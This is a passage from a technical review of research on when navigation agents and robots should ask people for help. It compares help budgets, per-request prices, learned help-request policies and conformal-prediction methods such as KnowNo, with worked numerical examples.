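| Learned, price 0.5 | 59.0 | 0.06 | 49.4 | 0.15 |

In unseen environments, with about two questions per episode, the agent using a simple threshold rule succeeded 80.7% of the time and the learned agent 73.2%. In seen environments, the learned agent did better, succeeding 79.0% of the time with 1.25 questions per episode, compared with 75.9% and 1.34 questions for the threshold agent. As with the map rules in the towel study, some of what the agent learned about when to ask seems to have been knowledge of particular buildings.

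Chi and colleagues judged the two agents to be about equal. They compared success with requests as a share of all actions, and the two curves nearly coincide. But the learned agent made more moves, about 5.5 per episode in unseen environments against 4.9 for the other agent, which lowers its share for the same number of requests. A person who has to answer the requests is more likely to care about their number than their share.

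The learned agent was also very sensitive to the price. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the number of questions in unseen environments from 1.92 to 0.15, and the agent then succeeded barely more often than one that couldn't ask. Success and failure differ by 4 points of reward, so, ignoring shaping and discounting, a question priced at 0.5 is worth asking when it raises the chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points. Two questions raised the threshold agent's success rate by almost 34 percentage points, or about 17 each, so the learned agent would have earned more reward by copying the threshold rule than by almost never asking. Training had settled on a poor policy, as reinforcement learning often does when an action has an immediate penalty and a delayed benefit.

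The learned agent did cope better with wrong answers, because it asked more often when some of them were false.

### Training with a helper who is sometimes absent

In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained agents to find objects in AI2-THOR kitchens, with no separate penalty for requests. A request in effect asks whether the target is in view. The helper replies with a mask, an image the same size as the camera's in which the target's pixels are 1 and all others are 0. If the target is an apple behind a toaster at the edge of the picture, the mask shows where it is, but the agent still has to work out how to get there. If the mask is empty, the agent can look elsewhere.

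The agent received a reward of 10 for finding the object and a penalty of 0.01 for every step, whether it moved or asked. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the penalties could total no more than 5. Even with such small penalties, an agent whose helper was always present during training asked on only 25–42% of its steps, depending on whether the kitchens and objects were new to it. Fewer than one request in 200 immediately followed another. A second request from the same spot returns the same mask and uses up a step, which was evidently enough to discourage repeated requests.

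An agent that could ask for help without penalty also came to depend on it, so Zhang and colleagues trained other agents whose helper was present in only 75% or 25% of episodes. These agents could observe whether the helper was there.

| Helper in training | Helper in testing | Familiar kitchens and objects: success (%) | New kitchens: success (%) | New kitchens and objects: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
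| No ask action | Absent | 35.2 | 18.6 | 11.9 |
| Always present | Absent | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Present in 75% | Absent | 33.9 | 18.1 | 6.7 |
| Present in 25% | Absent | 40.6 | 23.1 | 7.9 |
| Always present | Present | 70.9 | 71.4 | 26.3 |
| Present in 75% | Present | 72.1 | 50.1 | 8.6 |
| Present in 25% | Present | 51.6 | 35.7 | 6.6 |

The agent that always had a helper in training performed very poorly without one, even in kitchens it knew. It had probably never learned to recognise objects well, because the masks already identified them. Removing the helper from a quarter of the training episodes raised its performance without help to about that of an agent that could never ask. But it then benefited less from help in new kitchens, where it succeeded 50.1% of the time instead of 71.4%.

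In the last column, which covers new kitchens with new objects, the two agents trained with a part-time helper did worse than the agent with no ask action, even when the helper was present. The test covered only five kitchens and two new objects, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, training on a mixture of episodes with and without a helper doesn't appear to teach a general skill of using help when it is available.

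To see what each request could have told the agent, Zhang and colleagues devised a measure of uncertainty about the target's position. Every possible position starts with a likelihood of 1. Looking at a position from up to 1 m away and not finding the target lowers its likelihood to 0. Between 1 m and 2 m, a look has a smaller effect, and beyond that it has none. An empty mask rules out every position in view, however far away. The uncertainty is then

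$$\lambda = \sum_p \Phi_p - \max_p \Phi_p,$$

where $\Phi_p$ is the likelihood at position $p$. With 20 equally likely positions, it is 20 − 1 = 19. If the agent looks closely at 5 empty ones, it falls to 14, and if an empty mask then rules out 8 more distant ones, it falls to 6. Once only one position is left, it is 0. This assumes that the agent remembers everything it has seen, which a trained network may not do. The agent never receives the number, which the researchers used only afterwards, to judge the quality of its requests.

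### A second policy on top of a frozen navigator

In *Just Ask* and *Good Time to Ask*, the same policy learns to navigate and to ask. The alternative is to freeze a finished navigation policy, so that training can't change it, and train a small help-request policy alongside it. This takes much less training, and the agent can't forget how to navigate while it learns to ask.

Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, trained a separate help-request policy for a navigator that knows the coordinates of its destination but must find a way past obstacles and dead ends. The policy reads the features that the frozen network extracts from each camera image, along with the distance and direction to the goal, and chooses whether the navigator or the helper makes the next move. It can learn to recognise when the extracted features give the navigator too little information, without a designer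 having to define uncertainty. It trained for only 250,000 steps, about 1,500 episodes, with a shortest-path program as the helper.

The reward consists of a bonus for reaching the goal and a term for progress towards it, minus this penalty whenever the helper moves the agent:

$$\lambda_h\,(1-c_t)\,\frac{h_t}{h_t+a_t}.$$

Here $\lambda_h$ scales the penalty, and the fraction is the helper's share of all moves so far, so the penalty grows as the agent relies more on help. The middle term depends on $c_t$, the gap between the policy's probabilities for asking and carrying on. Suppose $\lambda_h$ is 0.5 and the helper has made 30% of the moves. If the policy asks with a probability of 0.6, $c_t$ is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.12. If that probability is 0.95, $c_t$ is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.015.

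This incentive is odd because it discourages hesitant requests, yet a policy can avoid nearly the whole penalty by becoming certain that it should ask. The term also measures uncertainty about whether to ask rather than about which way to go. In practice, the trained policy didn't fully exploit the loophole, and the price per request did control how much the agent asked.

| Price weight $\lambda_h$ | Success (%) | Share of moves made by the helper (%) | Gain in success per unit of help |
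|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 52.3 | 0 | – |
| 1.0 | 62.2 | 12.6 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 90.6 | 30.0 | 1.28 |
| 0.0 | 95.9 | 71.4 | 0.61 |

Igbinedion obtained these results in a different collection of scanned buildings from the one used in training. The last column is the increase in success divided by the helper's share of the moves. This ratio fell when the weight rose from 0.5 to 1.0, although an agent penalized more for each request would be expected to drop its least useful requests first and get more out of the rest. Help that ends too soon may leave the agent inside the dead end where it got stuck, but the experiment can't establish whether this is the reason.

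Igbinedion also tested the agent in a simulated copy of a university building, with a real person steering by joystick when it asked for help. The navigator reached the goal in 1 of 14 episodes alone and in 13 of 14 when the person made 23% of the moves. This is a very small sample, with only one person helping, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck. The test doesn't show how much the timing of the requests contributed, because Igbinedion compared the policy only with the unaided navigator. A person who took over at random moments might also have freed the robot from many dead ends.

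Singh and colleagues had already made that comparison with a similar design. Their help-request policy reads the memory of a frozen navigator that searches simulated apartments for an object. The navigator found the object in 52% of episodes alone and in 86% when a helper made about 12% of the moves. An agent that asked at random needed help on 41% of its moves to get above 90%, while the learned policy got above 92% with help on 17%. A fixed schedule of ten moves by the navigator followed by 40 by the helper also did worse, with a success rate of 82%, while the learned policy needed only 17 of the helper's moves on average.

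The learned policy also beat the threshold rule from *Just Ask*. When the helper was available for only 20 moves per episode, the learned policy succeeded 70% of the time and the threshold rule 61%. Chi and colleagues found the reverse in unseen environments. The difference may lie in the information available to each policy. The threshold rule uses only the action probabilities at a single moment, and an agent can be confident about which way to turn even after searching the same two rooms for 100 steps. The navigator's memory may hold traces of that failed search. An agent following written directions for five moves has much less to remember.

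In a third comparison, the agent has to find the source of a sound that may stop at any time. *CAVEN* (Liu, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned policy to decide at each point whether the agent should navigate alone, ask a question or request directions. With distracting noises in the background, the agent succeeded in 21.3% of episodes using this policy, 19.6% using a rule based on its uncertainty and 16.9% using random choices. The test had 1,000 episodes, so the 1.7-point lead over the uncertainty rule could be due to chance.

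### Asking all the time, or again from the same place

Asking at every step can be a reasonable response to the reward rather than a fault of training. When Singh and colleagues replaced their navigator with one that moved at random, the help-request policy handed 99% of the moves to the helper. The reward subtracted 10 for a failed episode, 1 for the first request and 0.01 for each move by the helper. The helper made 27 moves on average, so the total penalty for help was 1.27, compared with 10 for failing. Singh and colleagues kept the penalty for further help small because once a person has been interrupted, giving two directions is hardly more trouble than giving one.

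The same figures show when a good policy should ask for help. If the helper makes 17 moves, the penalty for help is 1.17 per episode. With a failure penalty of 10, asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 12 percentage points. If the failure penalty is 30, a gain of 4 points is enough. If it is only 1, asking is never worthwhile, because the first request carries the same penalty as a failure. Singh and colleagues trained a single policy on failure penalties from 1 to 30 and told it which one applied in each episode. Someone who doesn't want to be disturbed in the evening can then choose a lower failure penalty without retraining the agent. This deals with the main practical difficulty in *Just Ask*, which needed a separate agent for each request penalty.

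A frozen navigator can't learn from the help it gets, so it may return to the same spot and ask again, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge would frustrate users. Agents that learn to navigate and ask together have a similar problem once training ends. Chi and colleagues found that theirs kept asking in similar situations, so they trained it further on routes it had completed with help. After training on 1,500 such routes in new buildings, it succeeded on 55.4% of other routes in those buildings without asking for help, compared with 50.4% after training on the same amount of data from an earlier method that generates its own artificial directions.

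Liu and colleagues designed the penalty for requests to discourage repetition. Their reward gives the agent 10 for success and 1 for each move towards the sound. The penalty for asking for directions rises with each request and levels off near 0.6 when the agent has used up its allowance. If the agent asks again soon after a request, it also loses 0.5 divided by the number of steps in between, so 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two. This extra penalty spreads requests out, but it also penalizes an agent that has misunderstood an answer and needs to ask again at once.

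An agent's success can depend on which questions are penalized as well as on the size of the penalty. In *CAVEN*, the agent can describe its intended route and ask whether it is correct. If it is, the helper only has to say yes. The agent succeeded in 32.1% of episodes when these correct questions carried the full penalty, 36.5% when they carried half, and 42.0% when they carried none. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger difference in penalty between right and wrong questions, which gives the agent an incentive to predict its route more accurately. Some of the improvement may come from the agent asking more questions when correct ones carry no penalty.

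### Rewarding requests that turn out to help

Training by trial and error takes far more questions than anyone would answer. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment for 10 million steps and Singh and colleagues for 15 million, so both had to use a program in place of a person. Jiang, Paris and colleagues avoided this in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) by using offline reinforcement learning, which trains the policy only on recorded episodes. Their robot explores unknown terrain while a person watches remotely. When it asks for help, the person can place a waypoint on the map to steer it past an obstacle.

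The records covered 134 episodes in simulated tunnels, and some of the help came from a model of how novices and experts place waypoints. If the robot rarely asked for help in some type of situation, a policy learned from records can greatly overestimate the value of asking there, and nothing in the data corrects the error. The training method therefore lowers the estimated value of actions that the records don't support well.

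The network also predicts how much progress the robot will make alone and how much will follow if a person steps in. These predictions are close to $p_0$ and $p_1$ in the basic rule, except that they are about explored area instead of success. The policy can use whatever the network learns in order to make them, but it decides by the estimated long-term reward of each choice.

That reward pays for good requests instead of charging for all of them. An ordinary step earns 1 if the robot explores new ground and −1 if it doesn't. A request that leads to help and then to progress earns

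$$1 + \frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the newly explored area. This comes to between 6 and 11. Help without progress earns −1. If the person ignores the request, the robot earns 1 if it stays stuck, since it was right to ask, and −1 if it gets going by itself.

The weak point is that the robot is rewarded for any progress after help, including progress it would have made alone. In principle, it could collect large rewards by asking just before an easy stretch. Jiang and colleagues tested how much the help itself mattered by replaying 40 situations with and without it. On average, the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, so most requests probably didn't come just before easy stretches.

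In simulation with novice help, the robot explored 217 m² under the full method and 190 m² under a fixed rule that asked when it had stopped moving or had found nothing new for a while. Without its two predictions, the method covered 199 m². A much simpler rule that used the predictions directly, asking when expected progress without help was low and the expected benefit of help was high, covered 205 m². With expert help, the full method again explored the most, and the simple rule and the version without predictions were about level. Estimating what would happen with and without help was thus at least as important as reinforcement learning, though the two worked best together.

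Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with 20 people, most of them novices. Each supervised the robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while also checking photographs of objects it had detected. The robot explored 569 m² when it never asked for help, 596 m² with the fixed rule and 678 m² with the learned policy. With the learned policy, it asked 10.7 times per session and 63% of its requests led to help and further progress, compared with 17.0 times and 47% under the fixed rule. Participants reported the lowest workload with the learned policy, but they rated its alerts as hardly more useful than those of the fixed rule, and their trust in the robot was no higher.

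## Fixed help budgets compared with a price per request

A help budget and a request price both keep an agent from asking at every step, but they define different problems. Let $S$ be 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $N$ be the number of requests in that episode. With a help budget of $B$, training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[S] \quad \text{with } N \le B \text{ in every episode,}$$

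where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over episodes. With a request price of $\lambda$, it looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[S] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

Nguyen and colleagues chose a budget for the towel task. Asking more often tends to raise the success rate, so the aim of succeeding conflicts with the aim of asking rarely. A budget limits the number of requests and leaves only the success rate to maximise. It is also easy for a user to set, because someone who allows three requests doesn't have to decide how many questions are as bad as one failed task.

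### The price as an exchange rate

A request price does the same job as a limit on the average number of requests. Suppose a user allows $b$ requests per episode on average, so that several questions in one episode can be offset by none in others. The usual way to handle such a limit is to subtract a penalty for exceeding it:

$$\mathbb{E}[S] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[N] - b).$$

The term $\lambda b$ is the same for every policy, so any policy that maximises this expression also maximises $\mathbb{E}[S] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N]$, the objective with a price per request.

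The best policy at a given price is also the best one for its own average number of requests. Call its average success $S_\lambda$ and its average number of requests $N_\lambda$. Any other policy, with averages $S'$ and $N'$, scores no higher at that price, so $S' - \lambda N' \le S_\lambda - \lambda N_\lambda$, or

$$S' \le S_\lambda + \lambda\,(N' - N_\lambda).$$

If the other policy asks no more often, the last term is zero or negative, and it can't succeed more often either.

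So $\lambda$ is an exchange rate between requests and successes. At a price of 0.1, ten requests are worth one success. A developer who has a target for the average number of requests but doesn't know the right price can train an agent, count its requests, and raise or lower the price until the average meets the target. However, the proof covers only the best policy at each price, and training may not find that policy. The agent in *Just Ask* nearly stopped asking at the highest price, although more questions would have earned it more reward.

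A cap on requests in every episode differs from a limit on the average. An agent that asks twice in half of its episodes and never in the others averages one request per episode, but it exceeds a cap of one request in half of them. A constant price per request can't enforce the cap, because it treats the fifth request in an episode the same as the first.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Half of an agent's episodes are easy, and one request for help raises its chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95. The other half are hard, and one request raises it from 0.20 to 0.70. The agent can tell easy episodes from hard ones, and we assume for now that a second request would add nothing.

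| Rule | Success, easy | Success, hard | Average success | Average requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Price of 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Budget of one, always spent | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 1 |

At a price of 0.1 per request, the agent asks only in hard episodes, because asking in an easy one raises its chance of success by only 0.05. The agent with a fixed budget succeeds slightly more often but asks twice as much. Over 1,000 episodes, it makes 500 extra requests for 25 extra successes. That is 20 requests per extra success, while at this price a success is worth only ten.

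Always using the full budget is still the right policy for this agent's task, because its objective doesn't penalize requests and it can't save unused ones for a harder episode.

Now suppose a second request does raise the chance of success in hard episodes from 0.70 to 0.85. That gain exceeds the price, so the agent with a price asks twice in hard episodes and never in easy ones. It averages one request per episode, the same as the agent with a budget, but its average success is 0.875 instead of 0.825. The difference comes entirely from moving requests from easy episodes to hard ones.

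However, a price can give only coarse control over how often the agent asks. In the first version of the example, every price between 0.05 and 0.50 leads to the same behaviour. Just above 0.50 the agent stops asking, and just below 0.05 it asks every time. To average 0.25 requests, it would have to ask in a random half of the hard episodes. These jumps become smaller when there are many different situations instead of two.

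The better constraint depends on who answers the requests. A company that pays remote operators for each call cares about the average number of calls. Someone at home who will tolerate at most two interruptions during a film needs a cap on requests.

### How Nguyen and colleagues set the budget

A fixed budget of two requests would be generous for a five-step task and tight for a 25-step one, so Nguyen and colleagues made the budget proportional to the length of the episode:

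$$B = \frac{T\tau}{k}.$$

The help budget is $T\tau/k$, where $T$ is the number of steps the agent may take, $\tau$ is the share of those steps that answers may cover, and $k$ is the number of moves each answer describes. The paper sets $\tau$ to 0.4 and $k$ to 4, so with 22 steps the budget is 22 × 0.4 / 4 = 2.2.

An agent can't make 2.2 requests, so the number is rounded at random. The agent gets two requests with a probability of 0.8 and three with a probability of 0.2, which keeps the average at 2.2. Answers cover 8.8 steps on average, or 40% of the episode. In the longest episodes, which have 25 steps, the agent is equally likely to get two or three requests. A five-step training task has a budget of 0.5, so the agent gets no help half the time.

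Random rounding makes it fair to compare helpers whose answers differ in length. Another helper that describes three moves at a time would have a budget of 2.93 requests for 22 steps. If budgets were always rounded down, both helpers would get two requests, but the first helper's answers would cover eight steps and the second's would cover six. With random rounding, both cover 8.8 steps on average.

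The formula needs a value for $T$, which Nguyen and colleagues computed differently in training and testing. In training, $T$ was the number of actions on the shortest path to the target, averaged when there were several suitable objects. Using that number in testing would have revealed the distance to the target, so they estimated $T$ from training routes between the same types of room, such as from a bathroom to a kitchen. They took the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the average route length, capped at 25 steps. If the training data had no such pair of rooms, they used 25.

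This creates a mismatch between training and testing. In training, a distant target always brought more steps and a larger budget. In testing, all trips from a bathroom to a kitchen have the same $T$, so if the two rooms are unusually far apart, the agent has too few steps and too few requests. The starting budget is also a less reliable clue to distance than it was in training, where only tasks of more than 20 steps could come with three requests.

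### When an agent with a budget should ask

An agent with a budget has to compare asking now with asking later. Suppose it has one request left and is at a junction where an answer would raise its chance of success by 0.15. It also has an even chance of later reaching a fork where an answer would add 0.40. Keeping the request is worth 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, so it should wait. Near the end of the episode, with no such fork ahead, keeping the request is worth nothing, so the agent should ask if an answer would help at all. A budget therefore effectively puts a price on each request too, but this price changes during the episode and falls to zero at the end.

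The agent in the towel study knew how many requests it had left, but its teacher never compared asking now with asking later. Under the uncertainty rule, an agent that is uncertain from the start will use most of its budget early, which is consistent with the large share of requests in the first fifth of the steps. The study's agent asked early more often in unseen buildings than in seen ones. This pattern follows from the teacher's rules, so it is weak evidence about the best time to ask.

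One of those rules made the agent use its remaining requests, but too late to follow the answers in full. With two requests left, the rule takes effect two steps before the end, and each answer describes four moves. The agent would have to start asking at least eight steps before the end to follow both answers completely.

Changing the budget after training is also risky. Under the formula, the agent in the towel study never started with more than three requests. If a user allowed it five, its network would receive a number that never occurred in training, with unpredictable effects. An agent trained with a price per request has a different problem if someone caps its requests after training, because it had no reason to learn to save them for later.

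### One policy for many prices

*Ask4Help*, by Singh and colleagues, lets the user change the trade-off without retraining. When the help-request policy calls for help, the helper makes the next move itself, so the unchanged navigator has no advice to misinterpret. Misinterpreted advice was the main source of failure in *Help, Anna!*. In training, the helper was a program that knew the shortest path.

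For object search, Singh and colleagues trained the navigator in 45 simulated apartments and kept the other quarter of the training apartments for the help-request policy. This avoids the problem of memorised training buildings that hampered the map rules in the towel study. The policy needed little data. Training it on 10% of the apartments (six) instead of 25% lowered the success rate by only 2 percentage points for the same amount of help.

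The user sets the trade-off between failing and asking for help by choosing the failure penalty. In training, the researchers drew this penalty at random for each episode and gave it to the policy as a learned code of 12 numbers. Only the ratio between the penalties for failure and for help matters. The penalty for the first request was always 1, so it ranged from equal to the failure penalty down to about 0.03 times it.

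The user sets a penalty, though, not an amount of help, so someone has to run the policy at each setting to find out how often it asks. In unseen apartments, letting the helper make 4% of the moves raised the success rate by 16 points, or about four points for each percent of moves. Between 86% and 92% success, the gain fell to little more than one point for each percent. This decline is consistent with a policy that asks first where help is most useful.

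Help improved the agent's success rate much more than the directness of its routes. Singh and colleagues consider this natural, since a good policy should ask only once the agent has searched thoroughly and can't find the object alone. That is nearly the opposite of the early asking in the towel study. The contrast is consistent with how the two schemes work, because a price per request penalizes early requests that turn out to be unnecessary and a fixed budget doesn't. But the studies differ in too many other ways to show that this caused the difference.

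The other task was room rearrangement. The agent sees the room and a picture of how it should look, and has to put the objects back.

| Who acts | Helper's share of actions (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 6.9 |
| Helper at random steps | 40 | 77.5 |
| Helper when the learned policy asks | 39 | 90.4 |
| Helper when the agent is unsure (threshold 0.2) | 48 | 81.4 |
| Helper when the agent is unsure (threshold 0.3) | 63 | 89.9 |
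| Helper at random steps | 70 | 89.6 |
| Helper alone | 100 | 92.8 |

Success rose from 6.9% to 90.4% mostly because the helper took two-fifths of the actions. A helper that took over equally often at random moments brought success to 77.5%, and better timing added about 13 points. Still, the threshold rule matched the learned policy only when the helper took 63% of the actions. The reward for this task had no failure penalty to vary, so the evidence for an adjustable trade-off comes from object search.

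Singh and colleagues also tested the object-search policy with 11 people from their institute as helpers, over 131 episodes. The agent succeeded in 81.6% of them, compared with 87.7% with the program as helper and 55.7% without help. People often ended the episode when they could see the object but the agent was still more than 1 m from it, which counts as a failure.

The same 131 episodes illustrate a weakness of prices. When the researchers replaced 80% of the program's moves with random ones, the policy asked for more help, raising the helper's share of the moves from 11% to 20%, and success fell to 61.8%. The policy had not been trained with an unreliable helper, so it probably kept asking because it was still lost. A fixed budget caps requests even when the help is bad, whereas a price limits them only through what the policy has learned.

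### An average of 17 moves and a limit of 20

Singh and colleagues limited the helper to 20 moves per episode in both training and testing. The learned policy's success rate was 70% with this cap and 86.3% without it. Without the cap, the policy used only 17 of the helper's moves on average.

A limit of 20 helper moves per episode can be far stricter than an average of 17 because some episodes need much more help than others. The navigator finds the object alone in about half of the episodes. If the policy called the helper only in the other half, an average of 17 would mean about 35 moves in each of those, well above the limit. The invented example showed the same effect, with hard episodes needing two requests and easy ones none.

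Some of the 16-point gap may have arisen because the capped policy had less help in total, and not only because it couldn't concentrate that help where it was needed. Its ceiling was 20 moves and many episodes needed none, so it probably averaged well below 17 moves. A fair test would match the two policies' average use of help.

### Combining a budget with a price

A designer can also let the agent ask freely up to a certain number and charge only for the rest. The penalty is then

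$$\lambda \max(0,\, N - B).$$

Ramrakhya and colleagues used this scheme for their fetching agents because people differ in how many questions they will tolerate. Each task requires a minimum of $K$ questions, where $K$ ranges from one to four. They trained separate agents with allowances of $K$, $K+1$, $K+2$ and $K+4$ questions. Agents with larger allowances asked more questions, succeeded more often, and handled unfamiliar forms of ambiguity better.

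The allowance was far from a strict limit. It never exceeded eight questions, but the agent asked between 10 and 15 in some test episodes. The success rate fell as the number of questions rose to about ten, presumably because the agent asks most when it is having difficulty. Success rose again beyond ten questions, in episodes that a strict cap would have cut off. Ramrakhya and colleagues take this rise as a sign that an agent that keeps asking can still work out which object the person wants.

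An allowance based on $K$ makes sense only in a simulator. In a real kitchen, the number of questions needed depends on how many similar cups there are, which neither the user nor the agent knows at the start.

Liu and colleagues capped only the number of times their sound-seeking agent could get directions from the helper. Directions counted towards the cap whether the agent asked for them outright or received them because it had described a wrong route. Describing a correct route did not count.

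Agents built on large language models can work with a question budget and prices without being trained to do so. In the instance-navigation system of Zhao and colleagues, the model's input before each decision includes the number of questions left, the price of each type of question, the answers so far and notes on where the agent has been. The researchers gave the same arrangement to four earlier agents, GTA, MapGPT, NavGPT and COIN, and compared it with letting them ask freely at every step. They counted a run as successful if the agent ended within 1.5 m of the right object.

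| Agent | Asking freely: success (%) | Asking freely: questions per episode | Budget and prices: success (%) | Budget and prices: questions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 26.7 | 8.25 | 26.0 | 3.44 |
| MapGPT | 15.9 | 8.87 | 16.5 | 3.28 |
| NavGPT | 14.8 | 9.02 | 14.3 | 3.21 |
| COIN | 18.6 | 9.06 | 13.0 | 2.61 |

Three of the agents asked about five fewer questions per episode and succeeded about as often as before, so most of their questions had evidently been useless. COIN's success rate fell by more than 5 points. It had been asking 3.58 questions about the route per episode and, unlike the others, stopped asking them entirely. The agents received the budget and the prices at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

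Zhao and colleagues' agent asked an average of 2.32 questions in easy episodes and 5.33 in hard ones. A strict cap at its overall average, between three and four, would have reduced its questions in hard episodes without affecting most easy ones. Most of the difference between easy and hard episodes came from asking whether an object in view was the right one, which the agent did 0.05 times per easy episode and 2.60 times per hard one. These questions were most common about 80% of the way through an episode, so an agent that had used up a small budget asking for directions early on could not have asked them.

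## Asking when more than one candidate action remains plausible

A designer can choose how often the agent's set of candidate actions must contain a correct one, and let that determine the number of requests, instead of setting a help budget or a penalty for each request. Conformal prediction does this by using past examples to set a cut-off on a planner's scores. The actions that reach the cut-off form the candidate set, and the cut-off is low enough that the set contains a correct action at the chosen rate. If the set contains exactly one action, the agent carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

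*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to robots that plan with a large language model, in a method called KnowNo. In the paper's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The instruction could mean either bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

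### From an instruction to a list of options

A language model can give a probability to any sentence, so a robot could simply compare the probabilities of the sentences describing each action. But longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities, because the model multiplies in another factor for every word or part of a word. The same action can also be worded in many ways, which divides its probability among them. KnowNo gets around both problems with a multiple-choice question:

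1. The language model reads a list of the objects in the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model reads the five options and picks a letter. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. The program removes every option that scores below the cut-off.
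4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If not, a person chooses from the remaining options or stops the robot when none is right. If the right answer is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing action.

### Calculating the cut-off

The robot can't decide when to ask from the scores alone, because a language model may give a wrong action a score of 0.9. *Just Ask* had the same problem with its threshold rule and tried several thresholds. Conformal prediction instead calculates the threshold from a calibration set, a collection of example tasks for which someone has marked the correct option.

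For each example, the calibration score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model nearly missed it. With $N$ examples and a permitted error rate of $\epsilon$, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is $\hat{q}$, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$.

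With 19 examples and a permitted error of 0.2, $k$ is 20 × 0.8 = 16. Suppose the 16th smallest score is 0.70. The robot then keeps options that score at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. In a new task, the plastic bowl scores 0.45, the metal bowl 0.35, and two other actions 0.12 and 0.08. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.75 and the metal one 0.15, the robot would have chosen the plastic bowl without asking.

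The 16th score is the right one because it gives the correct option an 80% chance of staying in the candidate set. If the new task and the 19 examples all come from the same source in no particular order, the new task's own calibration score, which is still unknown, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The correct option stays in the set if this score is no higher than the 16th smallest of the other 19, which happens when it ranks among the lowest 16 of the 20. The chance of that is 16/20.

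This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model is often confident and wrong, the correct options in the calibration set get low probabilities, so $\hat{q}$ rises and the robot keeps more options. A robot with a poor model therefore reaches the same coverage (the rate at which the candidate set contains a correct action) by asking more often.

A small calibration set limits how low the permitted error can be. At an error of 0.04, the 19 examples would give a $k$ of 20, but there is no 20th score, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask.

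### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over calibration sets as well as tasks. A set of 19 examples may happen to be easy, which makes the cut-off too strict. The true coverage for a single set of this size is typically between about 71% and 89%. With 400 examples, the range narrows to about 78–82%. Ren and colleagues used 400 and then lowered the cut-off slightly so that 99% of calibration sets would reach the target. For a target of 85%, this means aiming for about 89% on average. Labelling the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for plans with several steps.

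The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of task, so a robot could meet an 80% target and still fail every time on a rare kind, such as tasks involving metal in a microwave. The guarantee depends on new tasks resembling the calibration tasks, so calibrating on examples from one family's kitchen doesn't guarantee the same success rate in another's.

A correct option in the candidate set is useful only if the helper picks it, so the proof assumes that the helper always chooses correctly. It also assumes that the list of objects is complete and that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. Ren and colleagues name these assumptions as the method's main limitations.

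KnowNo doesn't account for the burden of asking, so the robot asks whenever two options reach the cut-off, even if either would do. If someone wants a soda and both Coke and Sprite are acceptable, the robot may still ask which. For such tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option with the highest score, which ensures only that the set of options reaching the cut-off contains at least one acceptable action. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a vision-language model to choose between a robot's possible actions and takes a more cautious approach. Its calibration score penalizes leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all of them instead of guessing what the user prefers.

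If the model's scores equal the true probabilities, KnowNo produces the smallest candidate sets on average of any method with the same coverage. Smaller sets don't always mean fewer requests for help, because the robot asks whenever a set contains more than one option. Two sets of two options average 2 and lead to two requests, whereas a set of one and a set of five average 3 but lead to only one. Ren and colleagues suggest designing a version that produces as many single-option sets as possible.

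### Plans with several steps

A candidate set that contains the correct action 80% of the time at each step isn't reliable enough for a long plan. If misses were independent, all the sets in a five-step plan would contain the correct action only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. But misses aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next.

Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole plans. Each example is a complete plan with the correct action marked at every step, and its calibration score comes from the step where the model gave that action the least probability:

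$$s = 1 - \min_t f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the probability of the correct action at step $t$. If a plan's three correct actions have probabilities of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60, the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The program works out the cut-off from these scores as before, and the robot uses it at every step. Whenever the weakest step reaches the cut-off, the others do too, so the chosen rate now applies to the whole plan.

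The robot can apply the cut-off one step at a time without knowing what comes later. As long as each candidate set contains the correct action, the robot either carries it out or gets it from the helper, and so stays in the kind of situation the calibration plans cover. The first set that omits the correct action counts as a failure, so later errors can't reduce the success rate further.

This argument can fail after an execution error. If the gripper drops an apple, the robot may face a situation that doesn't occur in any calibration plan. The argument can also fail when the helper picks an acceptable action. If several next actions are acceptable, the calibration follows only the one with the highest score, so the helper has to do the same. Ren and colleagues show the options in order of score and ask the person to pick the highest acceptable one. Someone who would rather have the fruit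 put away before the eggs may lead the robot into a sequence of actions that the proof doesn't cover.

### KnowNo on simulated and real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table, following instructions that were vague about an object's name, a number or a position. For example, "Put the yellow block next to the green bowl" might mean any of the bowl's four sides. Over 200 trials of each kind of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than any alternative. The alternatives missed the target by more as the instructions became more ambiguous.

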